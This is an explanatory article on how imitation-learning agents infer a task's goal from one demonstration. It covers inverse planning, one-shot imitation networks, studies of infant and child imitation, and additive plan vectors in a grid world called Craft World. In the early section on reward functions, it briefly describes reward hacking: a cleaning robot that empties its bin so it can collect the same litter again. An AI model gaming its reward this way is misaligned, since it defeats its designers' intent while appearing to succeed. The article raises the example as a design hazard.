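# How agents infer goals from a reference trajectory

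## A demonstration used as an instruction

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a machine learns behaviour from recordings of an expert. The expert may be a person steering a robot arm or a program that already solves the task. Usually engineers train the machine on many recordings of one task, and it learns to perform only that task. In the late 2010s researchers also began to use recordings as instructions. They show a machine that has finished training one recording of a task it has never performed and expect it to do that task, often in a place with a different layout. The recording doesn't include the expert's goal, so the machine has to infer it from what the expert did.

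An *agent* is anything that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot or a character in a simulated world. An *observation* is the information it receives at one moment, such as a camera image. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. A policy may pick one action or give each action a a probability π(a | o), where a is the action and o is the observation. A *trajectory* is the sequence of observations and actions in one run. A *demonstration* is a recorded trajectory of an expert, with or without the actions, and a *reference trajectory* is a demonstration that the agent receives at run time to specify which task to do. A *subtask* is a part of a task with its own result, such as chopping a tree.

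A *reward function* defines a goal explicitly by giving a number to each situation and action. A reinforcement learning agent searches, mostly by trial and error, for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over a whole run.

### Four ways to state a task

| Form of instruction | What the person supplies | What the agent works out |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | A formula that scores every situation, including those nobody foresaw | The whole behaviour |
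| List of subtasks | The parts of the task, in order, in a fixed vocabulary | How to carry out each part |
| Picture of the final state | An image of the finished scene | The steps, their order, and which details of the image matter |
| Reference trajectory | One performance of the task | What the expert was after, and how to get it in the present surroundings |

Reward functions are the most explicit of the four and often the hardest to write. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) warn that an agent can exploit a badly designed reward in ways its designer never wanted. A cleaning robot that earns a point for each piece of litter it collects can earn more by emptying the bin onto the floor and collecting the same litter again. In *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) points out that most researchers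 never have to design a reward function, because they work on benchmarks that come with one. People who build real applications have to write their own, and their choice can decide whether the project succeeds.

A list of subtasks is much easier to produce. *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2016) gave agents a short list of subtask names for each task in a crafting game. The lists for making planks and for making sticks both began with "get wood", but nobody told the agent what "get wood" meant. The agent trained one small policy per name and reused it in every task whose list contained that name. It ran the policies in the listed order, moving to the next when the current one produced a stop signal. On tasks of four or five steps, an agent that began with random actions and had no list almost never reached the reward at the end. The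 method still needed a reward function for training. Also, a person who writes "wood, then stone" imposes an order that the task itself may not require.

A picture of the finished scene lets a person specify the result without specifying how to reach it. In a new room, though, no such picture exists unless somebody has already done the job. Bian, Mendez and Hadfield (2022) could give their agent one in *Generalizing to New Tasks via One-Shot Compositional Subgoals* because they worked in simulation, and they also gave it a reference trajectory from a different environment. A final image is also a poor record of anything the task removes. For example, if the job was to break a rock, the last frame shows bare ground.

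In *One-Shot Imitation Learning*, Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) argued for reference trajectories on the grounds that a demonstration requires no shared language, that some skills, such as swimming, are hard to put into words, and that language systems could not yet describe a complex task to a robot precisely. The last point is now dated, since Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *In-Context Learning for Robots*, treat language as an ordinary input to robots, alongside demonstrations. Duan and colleagues also wrote that demonstrations can communicate essentially any manipulation task unambiguously, yet they ended the paper with plans for cases in which one demonstration leaves the objective unclear. Their concern about unclear objectives has held up better, since the same actions can fit several objectives in a cluttered scene, as a 2026 ICLR paper on robots that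 imitate from demonstrations given at run time points out. Gammelli and colleagues list "What should we learn to imitate?" among the field's basic design questions, because a recording always includes much that is irrelevant to the task.

### Copying actions and recovering reasons

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to learn from demonstrations. It trains a network π to give high probability to the action the expert took at each recorded observation. Training minimises the average of −log π(a | o) over the recorded pairs of observation o and action a. This requires recordings that include the actions, but no reward function or practice in the environment.

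Its best-known weakness is drift. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains that when the policy makes an error, the agent ends up in a situation that the recordings do not cover. The policy's predictions there are unreliable, so the agent moves further from the expert's path. More demonstrations reduce the problem, but collecting them takes more work.

A more important limit for an agent that must read a recording as an instruction is that a cloned policy contains no separate representation of the goal. If the tree is in the same place in every recording, "walk to the tree" and "walk four squares north" predict the expert's actions equally well, so the training objective favors neither.

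Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goal directly, by looking for a reward function on which the observed behaviour scores well. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and looks for the behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem in 2000, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts their two motives: to model how humans and animals learn, and to obtain a reward function for building capable agents. They held that a reward function often describes behaviour far more compactly than a policy does. For example, "reach the tree" applies to every map, whereas a list of moves applies to only one.

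Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every possible behaviour optimal, so it fits any recording and is useless. Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward function under which the expert's policy scores higher than every alternative by a margin. A later approach, maximum entropy, selects the most random policy that still accounts for the demonstrations, so as to assume as little as possible. Such rules select one candidate without showing that the others are wrong. Some of the ambiguity provably cannot be removed, because changes such as doubling every reward leave the expert's behaviour the same.

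### One demonstration of a new task

As of 2017, both methods trained the agent from scratch for each skill. Duan and colleagues complained that learning to imitate one skill did nothing to speed up learning the next, and they proposed training a single network to imitate in general. In this approach, called *one-shot imitation*, the agent does a new task after seeing one reference trajectory, with no further training.

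The policy, π(a | o, d), takes a whole demonstration d as input along with the current observation o. The training data contains many demonstrations of many tasks. Each training step draws two demonstrations of the same task, gives the network the first, and trains it to predict the expert's action at a moment picked from the second. Objects start in different places in the two demonstrations, so the network cannot succeed by replaying the first. It has to extract what the two share, which is mostly the task but also includes any habit the expert showed in both. Nothing in the procedure separates the task from these habits.

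"One-Shot Imitation Learning" tested the use of a demonstration as an instruction on block stacking, where a seven-jointed robot arm had to arrange between two and ten blocks into a given layout of towers. The network trained on 140 layouts, with 1,000 demonstrations of each and no reward function, and another 43 layouts were held back for testing. In a six-stage task, the moments of the demonstration that the network weighted most heavily fell into roughly six groups, one for each stage, although nobody had marked where the stages began.

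They compared a policy that saw the whole demonstration with one that saw only its last state. In block stacking, the final layout fully specifies the goal, and the last-state policy did as well as the other on short tasks. It fell behind on tasks with more stages, which they suggest is because the final layout does not show which block to move first. In a much simpler test, a point had to travel to one of several landmarks, and the last state alone gave the best performance in new situations. Only the end point mattered in that test, so the intermediate steps were a distraction rather than a useful guide to the order of moves.

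In *Task-Embedded Control Networks for Few-Shot Imitation Learning*, James, Bloesch and Davison (2018) compressed the demonstration much further. One network takes only the first and last camera frames and outputs a list of 20 numbers, which they call a sentence. Training moves sentences from demonstrations of the same task closer together and those from different tasks further apart. A second network takes the sentence and the current image and outputs the motor commands.

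In a simulated test, the robot had to reach for the correct one of three coloured targets after one video demonstration without action data. It succeeded 86% of the time. An earlier method, which adjusts the network's weights after each demonstration, had a 29% success rate, about the same as choosing at random. When James and colleagues removed the part of the training that separates tasks from one another, their own method's success rate fell to 10%. They then trained a version entirely in simulation and moved it to a real robot arm, which put an object into the correct container about 73% of the time after one demonstration by a human operator.

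Most of the failures on the real arm involved cups and plates, and the containers in training had all been bowls. James and colleagues also say they would not expect a network trained only to place objects to learn pushing from a demonstration. In this early work, a "new task" meant a new variation on a familiar kind of task. Larger models and datasets have since widened the range of familiar tasks, but Huang and colleagues note that broad prior training also gives a robot stronger learned tendencies, which can conflict with what the new demonstration shows. *HOST* (2026), a paper on robots that learn from a single human video, reviews earlier methods of this kind and concludes that they left the learning of truly new manipulation skills an open problem.

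A sentence, as James and colleagues use the term, also stays the same throughout a run. That is enough for one reach or one push, but in a task with several parts the agent must also keep track of which parts it has finished. In *Plan Arithmetic*, Devin, Geng and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem with plan vectors, lists of numbers that represent the subtasks in a trajectory. They built a small world to test these vectors.

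### Craft World

Bian and colleagues later called this environment Craft World, and its short rules make it a convenient running example. It is a grid seen from above, containing trees, rocks, logs, wheat, bread, hammers and axes. Their quantities and positions change at random with every run. The agent has six actions: it can move up, down, left or right, pick up an object on its square, and drop what it holds. It can carry logs, hammers and axes, one at a time. Trees and rocks block its way.

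There are five skills. To chop a tree, the agent carries an axe to the tree, which turns into logs. To build a house, it carries a hammer to logs. To break a rock, it carries a hammer to the rock, which disappears. To make bread, it carries an axe to wheat. To eat bread, it only has to step onto the bread's square, so it can eat bread by accident on its way to something else.

A task is a list of skills, with repeats allowed, such as chopping two trees and making bread. If order does not matter, there are 125 tasks (5 of one skill, 15 of two, 35 of three and 70 of four). If order matters, there are 780 (5, 25, 125 and 625). A task of four different skills has 24 possible orders, but a particular map may rule some out. For example, if no logs are lying about, the agent has to chop a tree before it can build a house.

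Devin and colleagues give the agent a reference trajectory from one map and start it on another. The reference contains no actions, and their main system uses only its first and last images. The agent never sees the list of skills. A run succeeds if the agent performs the same skills on the same types of object as the expert, in any order.

A single recording made in a different layout can fit several goals. Suppose the expert in the recording chops a tree, builds a house from the logs and breaks a rock. The agent starts on a map where everything is somewhere else and there are two rocks instead of one, so repeating the expert's moves would fail, and no sequence of actions could reproduce the recording's last image. The agent could aim only for a house, if it assumes the expert broke the rock just to clear the way. It could also aim for all three results, either in whatever order suits the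 new map or in the expert's order, if it saw enough of the recording to know it. The designers chose a scoring rule that favours the same three skills in any workable order, but the recording would look the same if they had chosen one of the other goals.

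## Two ways to infer a goal from behaviour

Someone who watches an expert chop a tree, build a house and break a rock can learn a lot about the expert's goal from how much effort went into breaking the rock. If the rock blocked the only way to the logs, the expert had to break it whether or not that was part of the goal. If the expert walked to the far corner of the map to break it, it was probably part of the goal. In *inverse planning*, a program infers the goal by calculating which one would make the observed behaviour sensible. One-shot imitation skips this calculation. Engineers instead train a network on pairs of demonstrations, and if the training goes well, the network's predictions are close to those the calculation would have given.

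### Inverse planning

The calculation rests on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, apply it to goals:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last term is the *prior*, the probability of the goal before any behaviour is observed. The term before it is the *likelihood*, the probability that an expert with this goal would act as the observed one did. A program multiplies the two for each candidate goal, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to one.

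The likelihood requires a theory of how experts choose. Baker and colleagues assume that every move has a small cost until the expert reaches the goal, and that the expert tends to choose cheap actions but sometimes doesn't. For each available action they compute C, the expected total cost of getting to the goal by way of that action, and set

P(action | goal, situation) ∝ exp(−β × C)

β measures how reliably the expert picks the best action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and at high values the expert almost never wastes a step. With β = 1 and a penalty of 1 per step, the best action is about 2.7 times as likely as one that adds one step, and about 7.4 times as likely as one that adds two.

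Baker and colleagues apply this rule to one action at a time. A cruder version, simple enough to work by hand, applies it to whole routes. Each step beyond the shortest route that achieves the goal makes a route e^β times less likely.

Suppose only two routes lead to a flag. One takes 10 steps. The other takes 14 and passes over a coin, which the expert picks up. The longer route wastes four steps if the expert's goal is "flag only" and none if it is "coin and flag". At β = 1, seeing the expert take it therefore favours "coin and flag" by e^4, or about 55 to 1.

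That figure ignores the normalising constants, the sums that make the probabilities of all routes to a given goal add up to one. With only two routes it is easy to put them back, and they change very little:

| Where the coin lies | Chance of the observed route if the goal is the flag only | Chance if the goal is coin and flag | Odds in favour of coin and flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the 14-step route, which the expert takes | 1.8% | 100% | 55.6 to 1 |
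| On the 10-step route, which the expert takes | 98.2% | 100% | 1.02 to 1 |

The expert picks up the coin in both rows, but the observer learns almost nothing from this in the lower row, because an expert who cared only about the flag would have taken the same route. On open ground, where many routes are equally short, the constants can differ a lot between goals, and a program has to compute them.

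These odds still have to be combined with the prior. If "flag only" was ten times as plausible before the run, the odds for "coin and flag" are only about 5.5 to 1 after the detour. A second run from a different starting point, with another four-step detour to the coin, would raise the odds to about 300 to 1.

The prior also prevents overfitting. Without it, an observer could explain any path perfectly by supposing that the expert wanted to visit every square on it. Baker and colleagues give goals with subgoals a lower prior probability than simple ones, so the observer favours an extra subgoal only if it explains enough seemingly wasted effort to outweigh its lower prior.

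### How well the calculation matches human judgement

Baker and colleagues tested whether people infer goals in this way. They showed animations to adults from MIT's pool of volunteers. In each one, an "alien", drawn as a moving dot, crossed a small maze towards one of the places marked A, B and C. In the first experiment, 16 people watched partial paths and rated how likely each goal was.

A wall stood in the way, with a gap in some versions. When an alien walked around an unbroken wall, people rated A and B about equally likely to be its goal, since the path was the shortest way to both. When the alien took the same path around a wall with a gap, they rated B much less likely, because an alien going to B would have cut through.

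This experiment was not a hard test of inverse planning, though. The best version, in which the alien may change its goal on the way, had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ratings, but a crude rule that uses only the alien's latest move reached 0.96. Their predictions differed mainly where the latest moves were ambiguous and the earlier path was informative.

The third experiment was a harder test for simple rules, and closer to the situation of an agent with a reference trajectory. In it, 23 adults watched an alien travel to a goal up to four times, then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. One route was direct and the other went through a possible subgoal. People expected the indirect route more strongly when the earlier detours had been longer, and when the alien had passed through the same midpoint from different starts. Their answers had a correlation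 of 0.96 with a model that allowed one subgoal, 0.54 with the latest-move rule, and −0.03, no better than chance, with a model that allowed only a single final goal.

In the best model for each experiment, the value of β that best fitted people's answers was 2 in the first, 0.5 in the second (where people judged the alien's goal at an earlier moment, after seeing the whole path) and 5 in the third. In the coin example, the four-step detour would count for about 7 to 1 with a β of 0.5 and almost 500 million to 1 with a β of 5. An engineer who builds an agent on inverse planning has to set β, and a single demonstration gives little evidence of how careful the demonstrator is.

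Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is simple. Their models are given the map, the costs and the fact that the dot has a goal. They also suggest that people may act almost optimally when moving in two dimensions, which would make the assumption of rationality unusually safe there.

### From a goal to a prediction

An agent with a reference trajectory needs to know what to do next, and a list of probable goals is only a step towards that. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, had already used inferred goals to predict how someone would act in a new situation or under changed constraints. The 2009 paper gives the formula:

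P(next actions | past actions) = sum over goals of P(next actions | goal) × P(goal | past actions)

Each goal implies a way of acting. The prediction is an average of these ways of acting, each weighted by the probability of its goal given what the observer has seen. The environment belongs in every term, but leaving it out makes the formula easier to read.

This method could be used directly for one-shot imitation. A program would use the reference trajectory to estimate how likely each goal is, then act in the new place as an expert with the most likely goal would. But it would need a list of candidate goals, a penalty for each action, and a planner to work out what an expert with each goal would do. That is feasible for Craft World, but nobody knows how to write the list of goals for a robot in a kitchen.

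### Inference learned by training

Training on pairs of demonstrations, as Duan and colleagues did for block stacking, removes the need for the list. The network receives one demonstration as its reference and predicts the expert's actions in another, made in a different layout. The reference therefore helps only to the extent that it shows what the two demonstrations have in common.

A short derivation gives the best prediction a network can make under this training. Let g be the task, d the reference, and h the history of the second run, which is everything that has happened in it so far, including the layout and the expert's earlier actions. The network assigns a probability q(a | d, h) to each possible next action a. The loss is the behavioural cloning loss, here the average of −log q(a | d, h) over the actions the expert took.

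The expert's next action may vary even among training examples that share the same reference and the same history. If the expert goes left in 70% of these examples and right in 30%, a network that gives "left" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61. The loss is 0.69 if the network gives "left" a probability of 0.5, and 0.76 if it gives 0.9. In general, the loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true frequencies, p(a | d, h).

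Those frequencies mix together examples from different tasks, so one can split them up by task:

p(a | d, h) = sum over g of P(g | d, h) × π_g(a | h)

Here π_g is the expert's policy for task g. The reference d doesn't appear inside π_g because, once the task is fixed, the way the expert did it in the first layout has no further bearing on what the expert does in the second. (This assumes that the two runs share nothing except the task.) The weights follow from Bayes' rule:

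P(g | d, h) ∝ P(g) × P(d | g) × P(h | g)

So the lowest-loss predictor averages the experts' policies for all the tasks, weighting each policy by the probability of its task given the reference and the history so far. Baker and colleagues use the same average for prediction. The prior P(g) is now how often each task came up in training, and the likelihoods reflect how the recorded experts behaved, with no assumption that they were efficient.

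Suppose half the training tasks are "flag only" and half are "coin and flag". The second layout has a fork, with the coin on the left branch and a route to the flag on the right that is four steps shorter. The best prediction is "left" with a probability of 98% if the expert made a four-step detour for the coin in the reference, and 51% if the coin in the reference lay on the direct route.

In the second case, the reference leaves the goal ambiguous. The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities reflect that uncertainty, but an agent at a fork has to go one way. If it always takes the likelier action, a difference of a percentage point or two determines whether it ever fetches a coin. If it samples from the predicted probabilities, it will sometimes turn right, and that turn becomes part of the history h. In training, only experts with the goal "flag only" turned right, so the network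 now predicts the actions of such an expert and the agent continues to the flag, even though the reference still doesn't show which goal is correct.

All this depends on a loss that scores probabilities. Some robots instead output a single motor command and are trained to minimize its squared distance from the expert's. The lowest-loss output is then the average of the expert's commands. If the expert sometimes steers left around a wall and sometimes right, that average may send the robot straight into the wall.

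### No goal inside, and none beyond the training tasks

The sum over tasks specifies what the network should output, but not how the network should compute it. A network could compute a probability for each task and then average, or it could use a collection of rules such as "if a tree disappeared in the reference, approach the nearest tree". If the outputs are equal, the loss is equal, so training does not favour a network with a separate representation of the goal. Engineers may therefore have no such representation to inspect. With inverse planning, they can print the candidate goals with their probabilities and correct the prior if it looks wrong.

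A trained network is better than inverse planning at discounting habits that don't depend on the goal. Suppose the recorded expert always circles a tree before chopping it. Inverse planning would treat the circling as wasted effort and search for a subgoal to explain it. A network trained on thousands of such runs has learned that experts circle trees whatever the task is, so it doesn't use the circling to identify the task. But it will probably circle trees as well, since it is trained to predict the expert's actions. It also needs many demonstrations to learn which habits are unrelated to the task.

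The greater weakness is that the network learns only the distinctions that affected its predictions in training. Suppose the coin was right beside the flag in every training layout. Then "get the coin" and "reach the flag" predicted the same actions, and confusing them did not increase the training loss. On a new map where the coin and the flag are far apart, which one the agent pursues depends on which features were easiest for the network to use.

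A distinction between goals can be visible in the reference and still have no effect on the inference. If no training task was "flag only", that goal has a prior of zero, so its posterior is zero whatever the likelihood. Even if the expert in the reference walks past the coin, the lowest-loss predictor for the training data will still fetch it. In inverse planning, a person can fix this by adding the goal to the list, but with a learned predictor, someone has to record more demonstrations.

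The same logic applies to the order of subtasks. If both experts in each training pair choose whichever order is shortest on their own map, the reference order adds nothing to what the layout already shows about the order in the second run, so the best predictor ignores it. If instead both experts in a pair always follow the same order, and this order varies from pair to pair, the reference order helps prediction and the network learns to copy it. This happens whether the task required that order or the two runs only shared a habit. The people who assemble the pairs therefore decide what counts as the task, often without meaning to.

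### Infants and the lamp

People also learn from demonstrations, and psychologists have tested whether they copy a demonstrator's actions or work out what the actions were for. The best-known experiments use a lamp that lights up when someone presses it. In 1988 Andrew Meltzoff reported that 12 infants aged 14 months watched an adult press the lamp with his forehead, and 8 of them did the same a week later. No infant who hadn't seen this pressed the lamp that way.

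In 2002 György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király varied the experiment with 27 infants. For some, the adult pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands while she pressed the lamp with her forehead. For the others, her hands were free. A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen her with free hands pressed the lamp with their own foreheads, compared with 21% of those who had seen her hands occupied.

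Inverse planning can explain this. When the adult's hands were free, she pressed the lamp with her head even though using her hands would have been easier, so using her head was probably part of the goal. When her hands were occupied, her head was the easiest option left, so the infants, whose own hands were free, did not need to copy her. Gergely, Bekkering and Király called this *rational imitation*.

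Two of the three later criticised the explanation. In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely point out that every infant in the 2002 study also pressed the lamp by hand, typically first. These infants already had an efficient way to turn on the light, yet most of those in the free-hands group went on to use their heads. If both copying an inefficient action and not copying it count as evidence for rationality, the theory is almost impossible to refute. Inverse planning runs the same risk whenever a researcher can adjust the priors and costs after seeing the result.

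Their revised theory adds a role for teaching. They argue that when an adult makes eye contact with an infant and speaks to them, the infant expects to learn something worth knowing, and accepts an odd method as the way to do the task unless the circumstances explain why the adult used it. In their experiment, 14-month-olds copied the head action only when the adult had addressed the demonstration to them.

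Others doubt that the infants reason about the adult's options. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that an adult bundled up in a blanket simply distracted the infants. They first reproduced the original pattern, with 10 of 14 infants copying the adult when her hands were free and 4 of 14 when they were occupied. For a further group, the adult wore the blanket throughout a five-minute warm-up game to let the infants get used to it. Although her hands were just as occupied, 11 of 15 infants copied her. If infants were reasoning about constraints, the longer exposure should have made the constraint more obvious and the copying rarer. The converse test was less convincing. When the adult had free hands but placed two red smiley faces on the table as a distraction, 8 of 15 infants copied her, which did not differ significantly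 from either original group.

Another explanation is based on posture. Infants have to put their hands on the table to lean forward, so they may find the action easier to copy from an adult whose hands are on the table too. Markus Paulus and colleagues found that infants often copied the adult when her hands rested on two balls on the table, and did so less when she held them in the air. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, reply that other explanations fit those results. The posture account also does not easily explain why infants who had got used to the blanket copied an adult whose posture did not match theirs.

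The effect doesn't always appear. In *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017) expected to find it and tested 63 children, some in a laboratory and others at home or in day care. But 46% of the children copied the adult both when her hands were visible (12 of 26) and when a blanket covered them (17 of 37). The adult never shivered or said she was cold, so the children may not have understood why she was holding a blanket. However, Heimann and colleagues note that another team had found the effect in 12-month-olds without any spoken explanation.

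Several laboratories have found that infants copy an adult less when the adult's hands are occupied, so the pattern is probably real under some conditions. But it is now fairly weak evidence that one-year-olds consider what else the demonstrator could have done, and much weaker than the evidence from the maze experiments that adults do.

### Children who copy useless steps

Slightly older children copy even actions they can see are pointless. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, compared 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda with 16 Scottish nursery children aged three and four. Each watched a person use a stick to get a reward out of a box. The person first poked the stick into a hole in the top, where it hit a barrier and had no effect, then opened a door in the front and drew out the reward.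 One version of the box was opaque and the other was transparent, which made the barrier visible.

Horner and Whiten measured what share of each subject's pokes went into the useless top hole. Among chimpanzees that began with the opaque box, the median was 59%, and it fell to 6% when they moved to the transparent box. Chimpanzees that began with the transparent box hardly ever poked the top, and mostly continued to ignore it when the box was opaque. The children made no such distinction between the boxes. Those who began with the opaque box directed 71% of their pokes at the top, and then 80% when they could see inside.

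Horner and Whiten tried to rule out the possibility that the children copied just to be polite. The demonstrator told them to do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward, a sticker, and then left the room while a camera behind some toys recorded them. In pilot tests, children copied even when the demonstrator was a glove puppet. They probably didn't copy out of ignorance either, since other studies had found that children of this age can tell which parts of a device matter. However, both groups watched a human, so only the children saw a member of their own species, and that difference between the groups remains.

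The coin example suggests that this behaviour, which psychologists call *over-imitation*, may be a reasonable inference about the goal rather than a failure to infer it. When an adult carefully performs a useless action three times in a row, that effortful detour is strong evidence for an extra goal, provided that the observer considers one. An observer whose only candidate is "get the reward" should treat the pokes as noise and drop them, as the chimpanzees did, but if "do it the way we do it" is also a candidate, the pokes are the best evidence for it. Király and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Ben Kenward in which preschoolers copied steps they had already found to be unnecessary, because they took the steps for social norms.

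This reading also fits an experiment by Stephen Want and Paul Harris, in which three-year-olds left out the useless steps. The demonstrator said "Oops" after the mistake, which gave the children a reason to attribute the wasted effort to chance. Horner and Whiten explain the contrast similarly, saying that their demonstrator repeated the pokes and never indicated that they were a mistake, so the children probably took them to be intentional.

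A network trained on pairs could learn either to copy the poking or to leave it out, depending on what the second demonstrator in each pair does. If the second demonstrator also pokes the top of the box, the network has to predict the poking and will learn to do it, even with a transparent box. It will learn to leave the poking out if the second demonstrators go straight to the front.

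## Computing what remains to be done

Devin and colleagues use subtraction to track how much of a task an agent has finished. Their system computes one vector for the reference trajectory and another for the agent's run so far, subtracts the second from the first, and gives the policy the difference. They call the two vectors *compositional plan vectors*.

### Subtracting the finished part

The vectors come from an *encoder*, a neural network g that takes in a trajectory and outputs a list of numbers. At time t, the policy gives each action a the probability

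π(a | o_t, g(reference) − g(own run up to t))

where o_t is the current observation. The policy needs o_t because the difference may stand for "chop a tree" without containing the tree's position. It receives no other information about the reference. Devin and colleagues reasoned that the least a policy must know about a task is which steps are still undone, so they built the network to pass on little else.

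The idea of doing arithmetic with meanings came from language research. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". They had not trained the vectors to do this. Devin and colleagues wanted vectors for skills that could be added and subtracted in the same way.

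In the original example, a box contains a red cube, and the task is to take it out and put in a yellow one. A version with two yellow cubes also covers a subtask that the agent must do twice. Let "red out" have the invented vector (3, 1) and "yellow in" the vector (1, 2). The reference vector for the whole task is then (3, 1) + (1, 2) + (1, 2) = (5, 5).

| Point in the agent's run | Vector of its own progress | Reference minus progress | What the difference stands for |
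|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | (5, 5) | Red out, yellow in, yellow in |
| Red cube removed | (3, 1) | (2, 4) | Yellow in, yellow in |
| One yellow cube placed | (4, 3) | (1, 2) | Yellow in |
| Both yellow cubes placed | (5, 5) | (0, 0) | Nothing |

Once one yellow cube is in the box, the policy receives (1, 2). It would receive the same vector at the start of a run whose reference showed only one yellow cube going in. A long task therefore becomes a short one as the agent works through it, so a policy trained on short tasks might manage longer ones.

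The vector's length encodes the number of repetitions, since (2, 4) points in the same direction as (1, 2) but is twice as long. James and colleagues scaled all their sentences, the equivalent lists in their system, to length 1. Scaling these plan vectors the same way would make "yellow in" and "yellow in, yellow in" identical.

Real plan vectors are harder to read than this. They had 512 numbers in Craft World and 64 in a robot simulation, the sizes that worked best out of four, and no single number has to correspond to a subtask. Different sets of subtasks can also have the same vector. If "green in" happened to be (4, 3), the policy could not distinguish it from "red out, yellow in". A vector of 512 numbers is long enough to avoid such overlaps, but the network only avoids them if training pushes it to.

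### Three training losses

The recordings have no labels marking where subtasks begin. The encoder and the policy train together on pairs of demonstrations to minimize the sum of three losses.

One is the usual behavioural cloning loss, with the difference of the two vectors as an extra input:

L_clone = sum over pairs and time steps of −log π(a_t | o_t, g(reference) − g(own run up to t))

Here a_t is the action the expert took at time t in the second recording of the pair. Training adjusts both the encoder and the policy, so the vectors change in ways that make the expert's next action easier to predict, but this loss doesn't require them to add up correctly.

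The *homomorphism loss* does. (A homomorphism is a mapping that turns one operation into another, in this case joining two recordings into adding two vectors.) It cuts a recording at time t, encodes both parts, and penalises the encoder if their sum is far from the vector of the whole recording. The formula compares distances:

l(x, p, n) = max(‖x − p‖ − ‖x − n‖ + 1, 0)

In it, x is the sum of the two parts' vectors, p is the vector of the whole recording, n is the vector of another recording, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. If x is 0.5 away from p and 1.2 away from n, the loss is 0.3. If n were 2 away from x, the loss would be zero.

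Without the comparison with n, an encoder that gave every recording a vector of zeros would satisfy the requirement perfectly. But the comparison also makes the requirement loose. In the example with zero loss, the sum still differs from the whole by 0.5, and training doesn't reduce that error any further. An error of that size may not matter in a task with two parts, but errors can accumulate over sixteen parts.

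The *pair loss*, which Devin and colleagues adapted from James and colleagues, uses the same formula, but x is the vector of a demonstration, p the vector of its paired reference, and n the vector of a reference from another pair. The loss draws together the vectors of recordings that show the same task in different places, so that the vector depends on what the expert did and not on how the map looked. Because the recordings have no task labels, n will sometimes come from a recording of the same task by chance, but this is rare. Craft World has 120 possible tasks of two to four skills, and if all lengths and skills are equally likely, two random tasks match about once in 70 draws.

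### Why the order disappears

One reason the plan vector loses the order of the subtasks is that addition gives the same result in either order, so (3, 1) + (1, 2) equals (1, 2) + (3, 1). Devin and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the order to the policy. In the cube task, the policy would have to learn in training that the box must be empty before a yellow cube can go in.

This argument assumes that a subtask has the same vector whenever the expert does it. An encoder that processes a full video could, in principle, give "chop a tree" one vector at the start of a run and a different one after the expert has built a house. The sums would then depend on the order of the subtasks, but an agent could no longer reuse the vector for chopping in new combinations, which was its purpose.

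The other reason is that the encoder never receives the middle of the recording. Devin and colleagues describe g as a function of a whole trajectory, but the version they built takes only the first and last observations:

π(a | o_t, g(first reference frame, last reference frame) − g(o_0, o_t))

If two experts in identical worlds break a rock and make bread in opposite orders, then stop on the same square, their recordings have the same first and last frames. No encoder of those frames can distinguish the recordings, whether or not the vectors are added afterwards. To preserve the order, an engineer would have to change both the input and the way of combining vectors.

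Together, the two design choices restrict the vectors even more. If the parts of a recording always added up exactly, every three states x, y and z would satisfy

g(x, z) = g(x, y) + g(y, z)

Mathematicians call this Sincov's equation, and *Atlas as solution of Sincov's inequality* (2016) gives its general solution. For vectors, the derivation takes two lines. Pick any fixed state c and define F(x) = g(c, x). The equation for c, x and y then reads F(y) = F(x) + g(x, y), so

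g(x, y) = F(y) − F(x)

A perfectly additive plan vector is therefore the change in some list of numbers F that describes a single state. It depends only on the start and end states, not on what happened between them.

In Craft World, a programmer could hand-write such an F that counts the trees, piles of logs, houses, rocks, wheat and bread on the map. Chopping turns one tree into one pile of logs, and building a house turns one pile of logs into one house. The changes in these counts determine exactly how many times the expert used each of the five skills. For example, if a recording ends with two fewer trees, two more log piles, one less wheat and one more bread than it started with, the expert must have chopped two trees and made one loaf. This makes Craft World an unusually favourable place to test additive vectors.

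A task that ends where it began gets the vector F(x) − F(x) = 0, the same as doing nothing. Devin and colleagues exclude such tasks, arguing that lifting a block and putting it back in exactly the same place, for example, makes no useful change. But people often want tasks done that leave no visible change, such as ringing a doorbell or testing a smoke alarm.

The encoder cannot infer rules about what happens between the two frames either. The frames can be the same whether a robot carries a cup level or tilts it on the way, and whether an expert walks around a wet floor or across it. The encoder also has no access to the detours that inverse planning uses as evidence of a goal.

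In one task in the robot simulation, the subtraction partly makes up for the missing frames. To put a cube into a closed box, the robot arm has to take off the lid, put the cube in and replace the lid. The lid is on the box in both the first and last frames, so if the vectors are perfectly additive, the reference vector represents only "cube in". The policy must have learned in training that the lid has to come off. Once it is off, the vector of the agent's own progress includes "lid off", and subtracting that leaves "cube in, lid on". The remaining goal therefore includes closing the box, although the reference never showed it open. However, nothing in the difference prevents the agent from closing the box before the cube is inside.

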